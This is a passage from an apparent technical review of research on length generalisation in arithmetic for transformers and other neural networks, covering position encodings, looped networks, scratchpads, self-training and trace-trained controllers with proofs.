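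They then replaced 50 of the 5,000 training examples with products of a 35-digit number and a three-digit number, a method they call train set priming. The network reached close to 100% on new problems of both sizes. With fine-tuning, the usual alternative, a network that had already learned the short problems needed 1,000 long examples to learn the 35-digit ones, and could then no longer solve the short ones.

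There was a minimum. With fewer than 25 long examples, the network didn't learn the 35-digit problems at all. For six-digit numbers, 10 examples were enough. The number needed also depended on how many short examples there were:

| Size of training set | 35-digit examples needed for 90% accuracy | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 70 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |

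Jelassi and colleagues describe this growth as logarithmic, meaning that the number of long examples needed rises by a roughly constant amount each time the training set becomes ten times larger. Three data points can't confirm the exact curve, but they show that adding short examples increased the number of long ones needed, although long examples made up a smaller share of the set.

The method takes more training than "fifty examples" suggests. The network went through its training set about 1,500 times before it learned the 35-digit problems, so it processed long examples around 75,000 times. According to the paper, the longer numbers came from a fixed set, while the three-digit numbers were generated anew during training. If the three-digit numbers in the 50 long examples were also regenerated, those examples could have produced thousands of different products.

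The result that Jelassi and colleagues call length generalisation does not meet the definition used here, because adding 35-digit numbers to the training set raises the training length to 35, and the researchers did not show the network solving anything longer. A network trained on numbers of up to five digits and on 35-digit numbers could multiply only numbers of those lengths. When the long examples covered only even lengths, it learned only even lengths. The researchers got above 95% accuracy at every length from 6 to 35 by using 500 long examples spread over all of those lengths, or about 17 per length on average.

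The network seems to handle each length separately, as in the experiment where Lee and colleagues left two-digit sums out of the training data. A multiplication rule that works at 34 and 36 digits would also work at 35, so the failure at odd lengths is strong evidence that the network had not learned such a rule.

The network must still have been using something from the short examples. There are about 9 × 10³⁴ different 35-digit numbers, so it could not have memorised the answers to the test problems. The researchers also say that 500 long examples alone would be far too few to teach multiplication at all these lengths. The network seems to learn most of the calculation from the short examples, and how to apply it at a particular length from the long ones. If so, a few well-chosen long examples can efficiently cover a known range of lengths, but they do not help with lengths left out of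 the training data.

### More passes over the same examples

A model can also train for longer on the data it has. In the Collatz experiments, every network in bases 6 and 8 fitted its training set within 1,500 steps. When the set had enough different numbers, accuracy on new numbers reached 90% at about the same time. When it had fewer, accuracy rose slowly over tens of thousands of further steps, or was still below 90% when training ended at 30,000 steps. Researchers call this delay between fitting the training data and solving new examples grokking.

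Stopping too early can make a model trained on a small dataset look worse than it is, but the experiments that showed this tested models on numbers from the same range as the training numbers. Anil and colleagues trained their parity models for 20,000 steps, until accuracy at the training lengths had settled, and still found poor accuracy on longer strings. Further training can even lower accuracy on longer numbers, as it did in some of Nogueira and colleagues' runs.

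Language models can show a similar decline on long texts. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), transformers trained with weight decay, a standard method that keeps weights small, did best on longer texts after about 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then got worse. Without weight decay, they peaked at 44,000 steps and scored 55% higher on a set of long-text tests, but by the end of training their accuracy on those tests had dropped to almost half its peak. The researchers suspect that the models adapt too closely to the length of their training texts. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, greatly reduced the problem.

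*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) reports the same effect in Mamba-2, a recurrent language model. The model failed on longer texts only after training on at least 7.5 times as much text as recommended by the Chinchilla scaling laws, which estimate how much text makes the best use of a given amount of computing power. Both studies show that a model can get worse at longer texts as it keeps training on familiar lengths. However, neither tested arithmetic, and they don't show that repetition itself is harmful, because they measured the total amount of training, which may include both new and repeated text.

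### New combinations and new lengths

The wider argument about whether data can teach a model a rule often concerns tests of something other than length generalisation. Developers trained MathGLM, a 2-billion-weight language model, on 50 million arithmetic examples and reported almost perfect results on multi-digit arithmetic. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in 2023 that it had not learned to multiply, because it made mistakes that a system with the rule would not make. But the number of examples doesn't indicate how long the numbers in them were. The mistakes would show a failure of length generalisation only if they occurred on numbers longer than those in training, since mistakes on familiar lengths would point instead to an unreliable or incomplete procedure.

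Thomm and colleagues (2024), in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, studied tasks that combine several simpler ones. Although their transformers had examples of the simpler tasks to learn from, they needed more data to learn the combination than to relearn all its parts from scratch.

Redhardt and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization*. They found that enlarging ordinary neural networks and their training sets was enough for the networks to solve new combinations of familiar parts, as long as the training tasks adequately covered the range of possible tasks.

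These two findings are compatible, since Thomm and colleagues measured how much data it takes to learn a combination, and Redhardt and colleagues asked whether enough data and a large enough network eventually work. Neither result is mainly about longer inputs. An eight-digit sum uses the same 200 table entries as a six-digit one, but it is more than another new combination of them because it has extra columns. A set of short sums does not meet Redhardt and colleagues' condition about coverage, since none of them has an eighth column, and adding more of them can never show the model what to do there.

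## Experiments that change how digits and positions are represented

A model trained on six-digit sums may fail at eight digits because it can't match the digits that belong in the same column. If so, better labels for the digits should help it add longer numbers, even if it trains only on short ones. Researchers have tested this by changing how the sums are written, how positions are encoded and how the network is built.

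### Losing the columns

A model trained only on sums of two-digit numbers, such as 57+48=105, sees at most nine positions, but 653+249=902 needs eleven. If the model uses absolute position encoding, it learns a separate list of numbers for each position, and the list for position 10 still holds its random starting values. The model has to predict the last digit of the answer from that position, and the random values don't help it find the 3 and the 9 it needs to add. Familiar positions can also mislead the model, because the third token was always the plus sign in training and is now the units digit of 653.

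Counting the distance between tokens doesn't solve the problem. Addition requires matching digits with the same place value, and the distance between them depends on the length of the second number. It is always one token more than that length, so the units digits are three tokens apart in 653+49 and four in 653+249.

Zhou and colleagues trained models that could add numbers 2.5 times as long as those in training. They split addition into two steps, finding the right pair of digits and adding them with the carry. They consider the first step the main difficulty, since the second has only a small, fixed set of cases. Their models' errors fit this view, because models trained on 10-digit sums often added a digit next to the correct one when they attempted 11-digit sums. The researchers then rewrote the sums so that the two digits of each column stood side by side. The models still failed, but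 the errors moved to neighbouring places in the answer.

### Rewriting the sum

Reversing the answer, so that 653+49=702 becomes 653+49=207, lets the model start with the units, as in column addition. Zhou and colleagues compared four position encodings, and reversing the digits improved results on longer numbers with all four. But the model still has to find the digits that belong to each column. If only the answer is reversed, the distance between an answer digit and the matching digit of the first number changes even within a sum. In this example, the 2 comes five tokens after the 3, and the 0 comes seven tokens after the 5.

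Zero-padding turns 653+49=702 into 653+049=0702, so all addition problems with numbers of up to three digits have the same layout. Four-digit problems still have a different layout, which the model may never have seen.

Index hints put a letter in front of each digit, so the same sum becomes a0b6c5d3+a0b0c4d9=a0b7c0d2. To fill in the digit after c in the answer, the model can look back for the earlier c's, which stand before 5 and 4. It can then find the digits by matching identical tokens, which attention does well, instead of working out their positions. In training, each sum starts from a randomly chosen letter, so the model practices all the letters even on short sums. The hints double the length of the text, and the model has to write them in its answer too. Without them, none of the four encodings that Zhou and colleagues tested worked on numbers longer than those in training, and two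 did poorly even on 40-digit sums, which were within the training length.

### Changing the position signal

Another option is to leave out the position encoding. A language model can still recover some information about order, because each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. But a single layer isn't enough, because attention computes a weighted sum, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Cho and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer without position encoding must start its answers to 12+34 and 42+31 with the same digit, although the correct answers are 46 and 73. They calculated that such a model could get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums and 0.13% of five-digit sums right.

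Relative encodings tell the model how far apart two tokens are. When the token at position i attends to the one at position j, the network adds a term for the distance to its attention score:

score = match between the two tokens' contents + b(i − j)

In a scheme called ALiBi, the added term is −r|i − j|, so attention fades steadily with distance. FIRE, the encoding that worked best for Zhou and colleagues, uses a learned function f of a ratio:

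b = f( log(c(i − j) + 1) / log(c·max(L, i) + 1) )

Here c and L are numbers the network learns. Because i − j is never larger than i, the ratio stays between 0 and 1 however long the text is, so a longer sum doesn't push f far outside the range it was trained on. Rotary encoding, which many open language models use, rotates each token's list of numbers by an angle that depends on its position, so the match between two tokens depends on their distance.

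Relative distances work well if the layout makes them line up with the columns. In *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2024) padded every number to a fixed width with blank tokens. At a width of 20, digits in the same column are always 21 tokens apart. Their transformer read the whole sum at once, produced all the answer digits in parallel, and trained on numbers of up to five digits. Its accuracy dropped sharply at six digits with absolute positions, but with relative positions it stayed high on much longer numbers and declined gradually until an abrupt fall at 50 digits. At that length the numbers filled the whole width, which removed the blanks that had always separated them in training. The researchers used a small set of longer sums to choose which version of each model to test, which may have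 inflated the results.

Randomised encodings give the model some training on every position it will need in testing. The tokens of a short training sum might get positions 4, 9, 17 and so on, always in increasing order but drawn from a range large enough for the longest test. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, this greatly improved FIRE, a relative encoding, but made another one worse.

Two experiments show that training a model on every position is not enough. Cho and colleagues used absolute positions that started from a random number, so that training covered every position they would later test, but their models still did poorly on longer sums. Sabbaghi and colleagues also used absolute positions but added zeros to the right of their training numbers, turning 57+48 into 57000+48000. The model got more than 99.9% of these shifted sums right but failed on long sums without the added zeros.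 In ten-digit sums, most of its errors were in the units digit, although it could add single digits. The units digit had always been zero in training when the high columns contained digits, and the researchers think the model learned this accidental connection.

### Giving each column its own number

Position coupling, the method behind Cho and colleagues' results on training length, gives the same position number to digits with the same place value. The table shows the numbers for 653+49, with zero-padding and a reversed answer:

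| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Coupled position | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

All three units digits, 3, 9 and 2, have position 8, and all the tens digits have position 7. The starting number, 6 in this example, is picked at random during training, so short sums train the model on the position numbers that long sums need.

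McLeish, Bansal and colleagues developed a very similar method at about the same time in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024). Their Abacus embeddings count digits from the start of each number. They reversed all the numbers and used no padding, so 653+49=702 becomes 356+94=207. Its position numbers are 1 2 3, 1 2 and 1 2 3, with 0 for the plus and equals signs. In training, the count starts anywhere from 1 to 100. They had earlier found that standard transformers struggled with multi-digit addition even with reversed digits and several million examples.

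The three methods that went furthest in 2024 compare as follows:

| Method | Training length | Tested up to | Exact match | Runs reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints, reversal, FIRE and randomised positions | 40 | 100 digits | over 98% at 100 digits | best of 10 |
| Abacus, with changes to the network | 20 | 100 digits | 99.1% averaged over longer sums | mean of 3 |
| Position coupling, reversal and padding | 30 | 200 digits | over 95% at 200 digits | median of 8 |

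The last column matters as much as the accuracy, because a mean or median of several runs is better evidence that a method works reliably. All ten of Zhou and colleagues' models were perfect on familiar lengths, but McLeish and colleagues report that their results on longer numbers ranged from near perfect at 100 digits to 0% at 90. When Cho and colleagues wrote their own version of index hints, it didn't get past 50 digits.

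McLeish and colleagues got their best result by combining Abacus embeddings with two changes to the network. They fed the original input into every layer again and ran a block of layers more than once. Without these changes, Abacus embeddings averaged 92.9% on longer sums. Ordinary transformers with other encodings did much worse on the same data, so most of the gain came from the embeddings.

None of these methods produced a model that can add numbers of any length. Zhou and colleagues had 102 hint symbols. McLeish and colleagues used starting numbers of at most 100 and answers of at most 21 digits, so their training covered positions up to 120. Cho and colleagues set the largest position number high enough to test 200 digits. Beyond these limits, the input contains labels the model was not trained on. But the designer can raise the limit without adding longer sums to the training data,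 which is impossible with ordinary absolute positions.

### Beyond two numbers

A position encoding designed for adding two numbers doesn't automatically suit other tasks. McLeish and colleagues trained models to sort up to ten numbers of up to ten digits. When the test numbers had up to 30 digits, Abacus embeddings scored 69% and FIRE 55%. When the lists had up to 30 numbers instead, Abacus scored 10% and FIRE 21%. Abacus embeddings encode a digit's position within its number but not the number's position in the list.

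Models have the same difficulty when adding many numbers. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, gave each token two position numbers, one for its column and one for the number it belonged to. Their models also wrote out running totals. For 57+48+96, a model writes 000, 750, 501 and 102, which are the totals 000, 057, 105 and 201 with their digits reversed. To write the next total, the model needs only the previous total and the next number in the list.

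The training sums had two to ten numbers of up to ten digits. The best small model, with two layers, had a median accuracy of at least 90% over six runs at every size up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. A correct answer at the largest size required 1,023 tokens without a mistake. Neither change was enough by itself. Models with coupled positions but no running totals scored close to zero beyond the training range, and models with running totals but FIRE or no position encoding failed at 13 numbers of 13 digits.

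The same team extended the method to multiplication with a third position number and a longer set of written steps. After training on numbers of up to ten digits, the models multiplied 20-digit numbers by 15-digit ones with a median accuracy of at least 78%. In each case, the researchers had to work out which digits belonged together before writing the code.

### Running the same layers again

A longer carry chain may need more calculation steps, but an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can do more steps on a longer input without new weights. Adding the binary numbers 011 and 001 (3 + 1) shows how this could work. The first pass adds each column without carrying, which gives 010, and records the carry from the units column. The second pass adds that carry to the second column, which gives 000 and a new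 carry. The third pass adds the new carry to the third column, which gives 100, or 4. Each pass uses the same procedure, and longer numbers may need only more passes.

Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, trained such a network on binary sums of fewer than 20 digits, with one pass per digit. They used no position encoding and didn't reverse the answers. The network was nearly perfect on numbers ten digits longer than those in training. An ordinary transformer 20 times as deep as the looped block failed at that length. The method requires the designer to supply the number of passes for each sum during training. In testing, the network either received that number too or stopped at the pass where its confidence was highest.

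Later experiments showed that success depends heavily on chance. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* repeated the binary addition task with 32 random seeds. Some runs handled much longer numbers, while others with similar accuracy at familiar lengths failed on slightly longer ones. The table gives average exact-match scores over test lengths from 20 to 60 digits. For the second column, the researchers used the correct answer to pick the best number of passes for each sum. For the third, they used a stopping rule that doesn't need the answer.

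| Passes in training | Best number of passes | Practical stopping rule | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% | 7.4 points |
| One per digit | 22.1% | 14.3% | 9.9 points |
| One per digit, plus or minus up to 5 at random | 30.9% | 29.6% | 5.9 points |
| Learned by the network | 45.0% | 39.2% | 2.7 points |

Varying the number of passes made the results steadier, probably because the network could no longer rely on stopping at one exact point. Even the best version averaged at least 90% accuracy only up to 30 digits. On a copying task, the learned rule gave the steadiest results but also the least accurate ones, so steady results don't guarantee that a network has learned a procedure that works on longer inputs.

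More passes can also do harm. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, studied two looped designs on tasks that apply a series of operations to a starting value. The networks continued past the training length, but their intermediate results gradually became less reliable and they rarely corrected their errors. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) concludes from theory that the learned update that carries information further with each pass also determines when additional passes become harmful.

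### Aids for pretrained models

Most of these successes come from small networks trained only on arithmetic. Barman and colleagues tested the same pretrained models with and without similar aids.

In the three smallest models, a single special token replaced each number. For 372+158, a separate encoder supplies the two values, along with their digits arranged in columns from the right, (2, 7, 3) and (8, 5, 1). A separate decoder then writes 0, 3, 5, which the program turns into 530. The larger models kept the original text, with a numerical signal added to the tokens of each number. They also had extra training targets for tracking columns, answer length and carries. The last row of the table shows a separate test of Abacus-style positions.

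| Model and aid | Training length | 1–2 digits longer, plain → aided | 3–4 digits longer, plain → aided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, number encoder and decoder | 6 | 0% → 58.34% | 0% → 1.36% |
| OPT-125M, number encoder and decoder | 6 | 0% → 58.96% | 0% → 1.47% |
| SmolLM-135M, number encoder and decoder | 6 | 15.85% → 59.27% | 0% → 1.47% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, numerical signal | 15 | 0.10% → 26.65% | 0% → 0.10% |
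| Lucie-7B, numerical signal | 30 | 13.60% → 33.55% | 2.29% → 8.18% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, numerical signal | 20 | 0% → 73.40% | 0% → 10.35% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Abacus-style positions | 20 | 0% → 72.85% | 0% → 34.20% |

With the number encoder and decoder, all three small models scored almost the same, although the plain versions had differed widely. This suggests that the added parts, rather than the language models, now limited the scores. The decoder had direct access to digits that were already lined up, but it solved almost no problems at nine and ten digits. This may be because a model trained on six-digit numbers gets no practice with the labels for later columns, unless the labels start from random points, as they do in Abacus and position coupling.

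The two Qwen3-0.6B results show why testing only slightly beyond the training length can mislead. The two aids look equally accurate at one or two extra digits, but the Abacus-style positions are more than three times as accurate at three or four, even though they were less accurate within the training length (91.8% against 98.5%).

Still, 34% at 23 and 24 digits is far below what McLeish and colleagues got at 100 digits. They trained networks from scratch on 20 million sums, while Barman and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on 50,000, and the experiments don't show which difference matters. Occasional slips can't account for the low score, because an error rate high enough to leave only 34% of those sums right would also leave fewer than 70% right within the training length.

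### Whether the designer has supplied the rule

These results support the alignment explanation, at least for small models, because with the same training lengths, the length of the numbers they could handle depended on how positions were numbered. But a critic can object that if finding the right digits is the main difficulty in addition, a code that labels the columns supplies most of the solution. Fan and colleagues call such encodings tailor-made for particular arithmetic problems, and *Position as Probability* (2025) describes them as hand-crafted supervision that stops working once the pattern of the task changes. Cho and colleagues themselves say their methods suit only tasks with a known structure.

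Barman and colleagues reply that Abacus-style positions supply an inductive bias, which makes the model favour one way of generalising from its examples over others, but no procedure for carrying or working through a column. Every learner needs such a bias, because many rules fit any finite set of sums. People get similar help when they learn to write numbers under one another with the units lined up.

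There is some evidence that the models learn to carry for themselves. Cho and colleagues examined a one-layer transformer with two attention heads, which are separate attention calculations within a layer. One head focuses on the two digits of the current column, and the other looks at the previous column, including the digit already written there. In 653+49, the tens digits, 5 and 4, add up to 9, which alone doesn't show whether there is a carry into the hundreds column. But the model has just written 0 in the tens column, so the total there must have been 10. The position numbers show the model where to look, but it had to learn from examples that there is a carry when the digits add up to 9 and the written digit is 0. These attention patterns show what information the model uses, though they don't prove that it calculates the carry in exactly this way.

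This reply works well for Abacus and position coupling, which only label the columns. It is weaker for the numerical signal that Barman and colleagues gave their larger models, because the extra training targets included the carries. Even for the position codes, the results show only that a model can learn to add and carry once place value is supplied, not that it could have discovered place value from the sums.

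A model that worked out its own position labels would answer the objection better. *Position as Probability* proposes a network that learns a probability for each possible position instead of receiving a fixed number. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) describes a version of position coupling in which the model predicts the position number of each token it writes, but it still learns from examples that give the correct numbers. *Rethinking Addressing in Language Models via Contexualized Equivariant Positional Encoding* (2025) tests an encoding that adjusts to the content of the text, without hand-assigned columns. After training on 20 million sums of up to about 40 digits, it scored roughly 33%, compared with 26.98% for FIRE. That is a real gain for a general method, but it is still far below the scores that models reach when a person labels the columns.

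## Experiments that teach the steps or let the model practise

Most of the models described so far learned only from questions and answers. Children also watch someone work through a sum, and then practise on harder ones. If a model fails on longer numbers because it was trained on answers alone, it should be able to add them once its training data shows the steps, or once it can practise on sums slightly too hard for it.

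### One sum, three ways

In binary, 3 + 1 = 4 is written 11 + 1 = 100. A training example that gives only the sum and its answer doesn't show the carry passing through two columns, so the model has to infer it.

With a scratchpad, the model works through the columns before it gives the answer. To add 11 and 01 in binary, it writes that 1+1 gives 0 carry 1, then that 1+0+1 gives 0 carry 1. The last carry gives 1, so the answer is 100. Each step depends on only one column and one carry, but the model still has to find the right digits in a text that gets longer as the numbers do.

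The third form is a trace of someone working on squared paper. For *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Hristo Papazov, Francesco D'Angelo and Nicolas Flammarion wrote an expert program that reads one square of a grid at a time, writes a symbol there and moves to a neighbouring square. It treats the first number as a running total and adds the digits of the second number to it one by one, starting from the right. A plus sign in the row below marks the column it is working on. The whole sum takes 29 steps, and these seven add the 1:

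| Step | Reads | Writes | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | blank | down |
| 11 | blank | blank | left |
| 12 | blank | blank | left |
| 13 | + | + | up |
| 14 | 1 | 0 | left |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | left |
| 16 | blank | 1 | down |

The program erases the 1, moves left along the lower row to the marker, then moves up to the units digit of the total. Starting there, it changes 11 to 100.

The trace doesn't show what the program remembers. If the erased digit had been a 0, steps 11 to 13 would look the same, but at step 14 the program would leave the 1 unchanged and move down. A learner that sees only the trace has to work out that it must remember the digit from step 10 until step 14.

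### Scratchpads

Nye and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained language models to write out intermediate calculations, and the 2023 study *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* tried simple and detailed scratchpads for addition. Patriota (2024) points out in *Arbitrary-Length Generalization for Addition in a Tiny Transformer* that neither study produced a model that could add numbers of any length. Cho and colleagues also found that written steps were not enough for adding long lists of numbers, since running totals worked well only together with coupled positions.

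Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, designed a scratchpad that makes the digits easier to find. It imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that edits a tape one symbol at a time. Each line copies the previous one with a few small changes. For 653+49, the second line could hold 65+4, a carry of 1 and the answer digit 2, and the third could hold 6, a carry of 1 and the digits 02. The next digits to add are always at the ends of the remaining numbers, so the model mostly copies. Any procedure that a computer can carry out can be written as a scratchpad of this kind.

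The results were good but limited. *Differentiable Exact Learning* reports that transformers trained to multiply 50-digit numbers by one- or three-digit numbers reached 97% accuracy when the longer number had 100 digits. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) also object, in an earlier version of that paper titled *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, that these scratchpads spell out the machine's state at every step, so the transformer only has to memorise an algorithm it has been given.

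Patriota had a two-layer transformer add one column at a time and left the rest to an ordinary program. To add 79 and 14, the program first gives the transformer the digits 9 and 4, and the transformer returns 13. The program then sends 13C71, where 13 is the last total and 7 and 1 are the next digits. The transformer returns 9, and the program assembles 93. After training on pieces of two-digit sums, the system solved more than 1,000 sums of numbers with up to 1,000 digits. But the transformer never receives more than five characters and has only about 2,000 possible inputs. The experiment shows that the column step is easy to learn when a program finds the digits and keeps track of the place.

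### Practice on slightly longer sums

A model can also make its own longer training examples. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a standard transformer with 14 million weights and no position encoding. All numbers were written backwards, units first. The model first trained on two million correct sums of up to 16 digits. It then answered 50,000 sums of 17 digits, and the researchers added those answers to the training data without checking them. After 1,500 more training steps, it answered 50,000 sums of 18 digits, and so on. After more than 80 rounds, it could add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. The same method extended copying from strings of 10 digits to over 120.

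This differs from ordinary training on longer examples because nobody gave the model correct answers to sums of more than 16 digits. The training length also rose by only one digit in each round, so the model did not have to go from 16 digits to 100 in a single step. The method needs a model that already gets most sums right at one digit beyond its training length. Many of the plain models that Barman and colleagues tested scored zero at one or two extra digits, so training on their own answers would not have helped them.

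Mistakes can build up because each round of training teaches the model its earlier errors and makes new ones more likely. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. It happened with multiplication and finding the shortest path through a maze, but not with reversed addition or copying. For the harder tasks, they filtered the model's answers before training on them. One filter selects answers by length, and the other, majority voting, keeps an answer only if enough of several attempts agree. Neither filter uses the correct answer, so a mistake will pass both if it has the right length and the model makes it every time. The models also failed badly when the problems got harder too quickly.

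The result is good evidence that an ordinary transformer can learn a procedure for 100-digit addition by gradient descent. It is weaker evidence that the model has a general rule, because a model with the rule would not need another round of training for each digit. In some tasks the models gained more per round as training went on, up to an exponential rate, so they may have been moving towards a general rule.

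### Rewarding the steps

Practice can also teach a model to use steps that are rare in its training data. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies this with parity, where the answer is 1 if the number of ones is odd. For the string 1011, a short example gives only the answer, 1, while a long example gives the running parity after each bit: 1, 1, 0, 1.

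The transformers first trained on 50-bit strings with ordinary next-token prediction. A quarter of the training examples were long and the rest were short. After more than ten million examples, the models still did no better than guessing when they always output the most probable token.

The models had nevertheless learned the long form. When the program picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, they wrote out the steps about a quarter of the time and got those answers right. To see why picking the most probable token hides this, let p be the share of long examples. The first token of a long example is always the first bit of the string, and half of the short examples happen to start with the same symbol. That gives a total share of p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2. After writing the first bit, the model therefore assigns these probabilities:

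- continue with the steps: 2p / (1 + p)
- stop: (1 − p) / (1 + p)

The model is more likely to stop than to continue when p is below one third. At p = 0.25, it stops with probability 0.6, so its most likely answer is just the first bit. In the experiments, accuracy also changed at a share of about one third.

The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more probable. Long answers are nearly always correct and short ones only half the time, so the correct answers contain a larger share of long ones than before. If the share was p, it becomes 2p / (1 + p), which doubles the odds of a long answer. In this simplified account, the share passes one third after only a few rounds:

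| Share of long examples at the start | After one round | Rounds needed to pass one third |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 1 |
| 10% | 18% | 3 |
| 1% | 2% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9 |

The transformers' accuracy rose quickly from guessing to 100%, and their answers grew from one token to 50. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that a simpler model, built from linear predictors, learns parity efficiently through the two stages together, provided that long examples do not become exponentially rarer as the strings get longer. For strings of d bits, it is enough for 1/d² of the examples to be long, or one in 2,500 at 50 bits. The guarantee doesn't extend to a share of 1/2ᵈ, or about one in a million billion at the same length.

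The first stage of training has to teach the model something that reinforcement learning can then strengthen. On five-digit multiplication, with written steps in a quarter of the examples, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about zero to 100%. On seven-digit multiplication, with steps in only a tenth of the examples, the model didn't learn to write out the steps during the first stage in any of three runs, and reinforcement learning couldn't make up for this.

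All the test strings were as long as the training strings, so the study did not test length generalisation. It does show that a model can fail because worked steps are scarce, even when it has enough capacity for the task. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 are trained in the same two stages, but on far more varied data.

### A small controller on an unlimited grid

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, published in November 2026, a small network called a controller learns to imitate the expert program on the grid. The grid has no edges, so it can hold numbers of any length.

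At each step, the controller reads the symbol x in its current square and looks up three tables of weights for that symbol, A, B and C. Its memory is a short list of numbers, h. It computes

- new memory: hₜ = A[xₜ] hₜ₋₁
- scores for the symbol to write: ŝₜ = B[xₜ] hₜ₋₁
- scores for the move: m̂ₜ = C[xₜ] hₜ₋₁

and then writes the symbol and makes the move with the highest scores. In the simplest solution, one number in h is 1 and the others are 0, and the place of the 1 in the list records what the controller is doing. In the trace above, reading a 1 at step 10 would shift it to the place that means "bring a one to the marker". Reading blanks would leave it there.

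Nothing in these equations depends on the length of the sum. The digits stay on the grid and the controller reads one square at a time, so the 5,000th column looks the same to it as the fifth. The memory holds 11 numbers for binary addition and 19 for decimal. The binary controller has 891 weights and the decimal one has 8,227.

The researchers trained the controllers by gradient descent to predict the expert's next symbol and move. They used 25 traces for binary addition and 250 for decimal addition, all from numbers of at most three digits. The traces included every sum of two single digits. Each trace has at most 70 steps, so the binary training set contains at most 1,750 steps, and the controller went through them many thousands of times.

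The tests used ten random pairs of numbers and every pair in which each number repeats a single digit, such as 777…7 + 444…4. The controller had to match the expert at every step. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made of nines takes 50,070,010 steps, and the first digit sends a carry through all the remaining columns. The table shows how many training runs passed at the longest length tested.

| Task | Training traces | Training length | Longest test | Runs that passed |
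|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

The nine binary addition runs differed in how long they trained and in how the learning rate rose at the start. More training did not reliably help. All nine runs solved the random 5,000-digit sums, but four failed on the repeated digits, which random tests alone would have missed. The team also tried a variant in which the weights are probabilities. It worked on binary tasks but couldn't fit even small sets of decimal examples, because the gradients vanished and learning stalled.

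### From long tests to a proof

A controller that adds 5,000-digit numbers could still fail at 5,001. To rule this out, the researchers turned trained controllers into explicit tables of rules. They ran a controller on sample sums, grouped memories that were nearly identical, and recorded which group followed which after each symbol. If two memories in the same group led to different behaviour, the researchers started again with a finer grouping. For binary addition this produced 22 states, twice as many as in the expert program, so the network had learned the same procedure but organised it differently.

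The proof for binary addition tracks the running total. After the expert has processed the last k digits of the second number, the total equals the first number plus the value of those k digits. Each round preserves this, so when no digits are left, the total is the complete sum. Checking 50 individual transitions then shows that the extracted controller makes the same moves as the expert, and induction extends the result to numbers of every length. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the eight proofs, and the researchers verified them. They cover addition and multiplication in both number bases, and a controller that runs other programs.

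That last controller has 4,335 weights and learned from 75 traces of five short programs. Its longest training input had five symbols, but it could then run those programs, and five it had never seen, on inputs of 500 symbols.

The proofs apply to the extracted tables, and they apply to the neural networks only if longer calculations never push a network's memory outside the groups already found. Some evidence supports this assumption. The table for binary addition stopped changing after the first few of 100 sample sums, and the networks passed tests of tens of millions of steps. But a very long calculation could in principle accumulate rounding errors that did not appear in the samples.

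### How much the traces give away

The special update equation was not essential. The researchers replaced the controller with a simple recurrent network and with a GRU, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in memory. Trained on the same number of short traces, both reached 5,000 digits in binary addition and 1,000 in binary multiplication. Delétang and colleagues had found that a simple recurrent network trained on answers alone, with no external memory, had near-chance accuracy on binary addition. None of the runs with the replacement controllers used decimal numbers. They were also selected runs with different settings, so they show that success is possible but not how often it happens.

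The traces teach much more than answers alone. They show where to look, in what order to work and when to put down a marker, all following a procedure that a person designed. The researchers used traces partly because Gold proved in 1967 that no method can identify every computable function from inputs and outputs alone, although his theorem doesn't rule out a network learning addition that way. They also usually gave the controller exactly as many memory numbers as the expert has states. That choice mattered less, because binary addition also reached 5,000 digits with 8, 14 or 17 numbers instead of 11, and fell short only with 5.

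Earlier systems had even more help. In 2017, Cai, Shin and Song trained a recurrent network on 200 traces involving numbers with up to three digits. It could then add 5,000-digit numbers, and they proved that it did so correctly. Their traces also showed which subroutine the expert was calling and when each one ended. *Differentiable Exact Learning* leaves out this information, so the controller has to learn what to remember.

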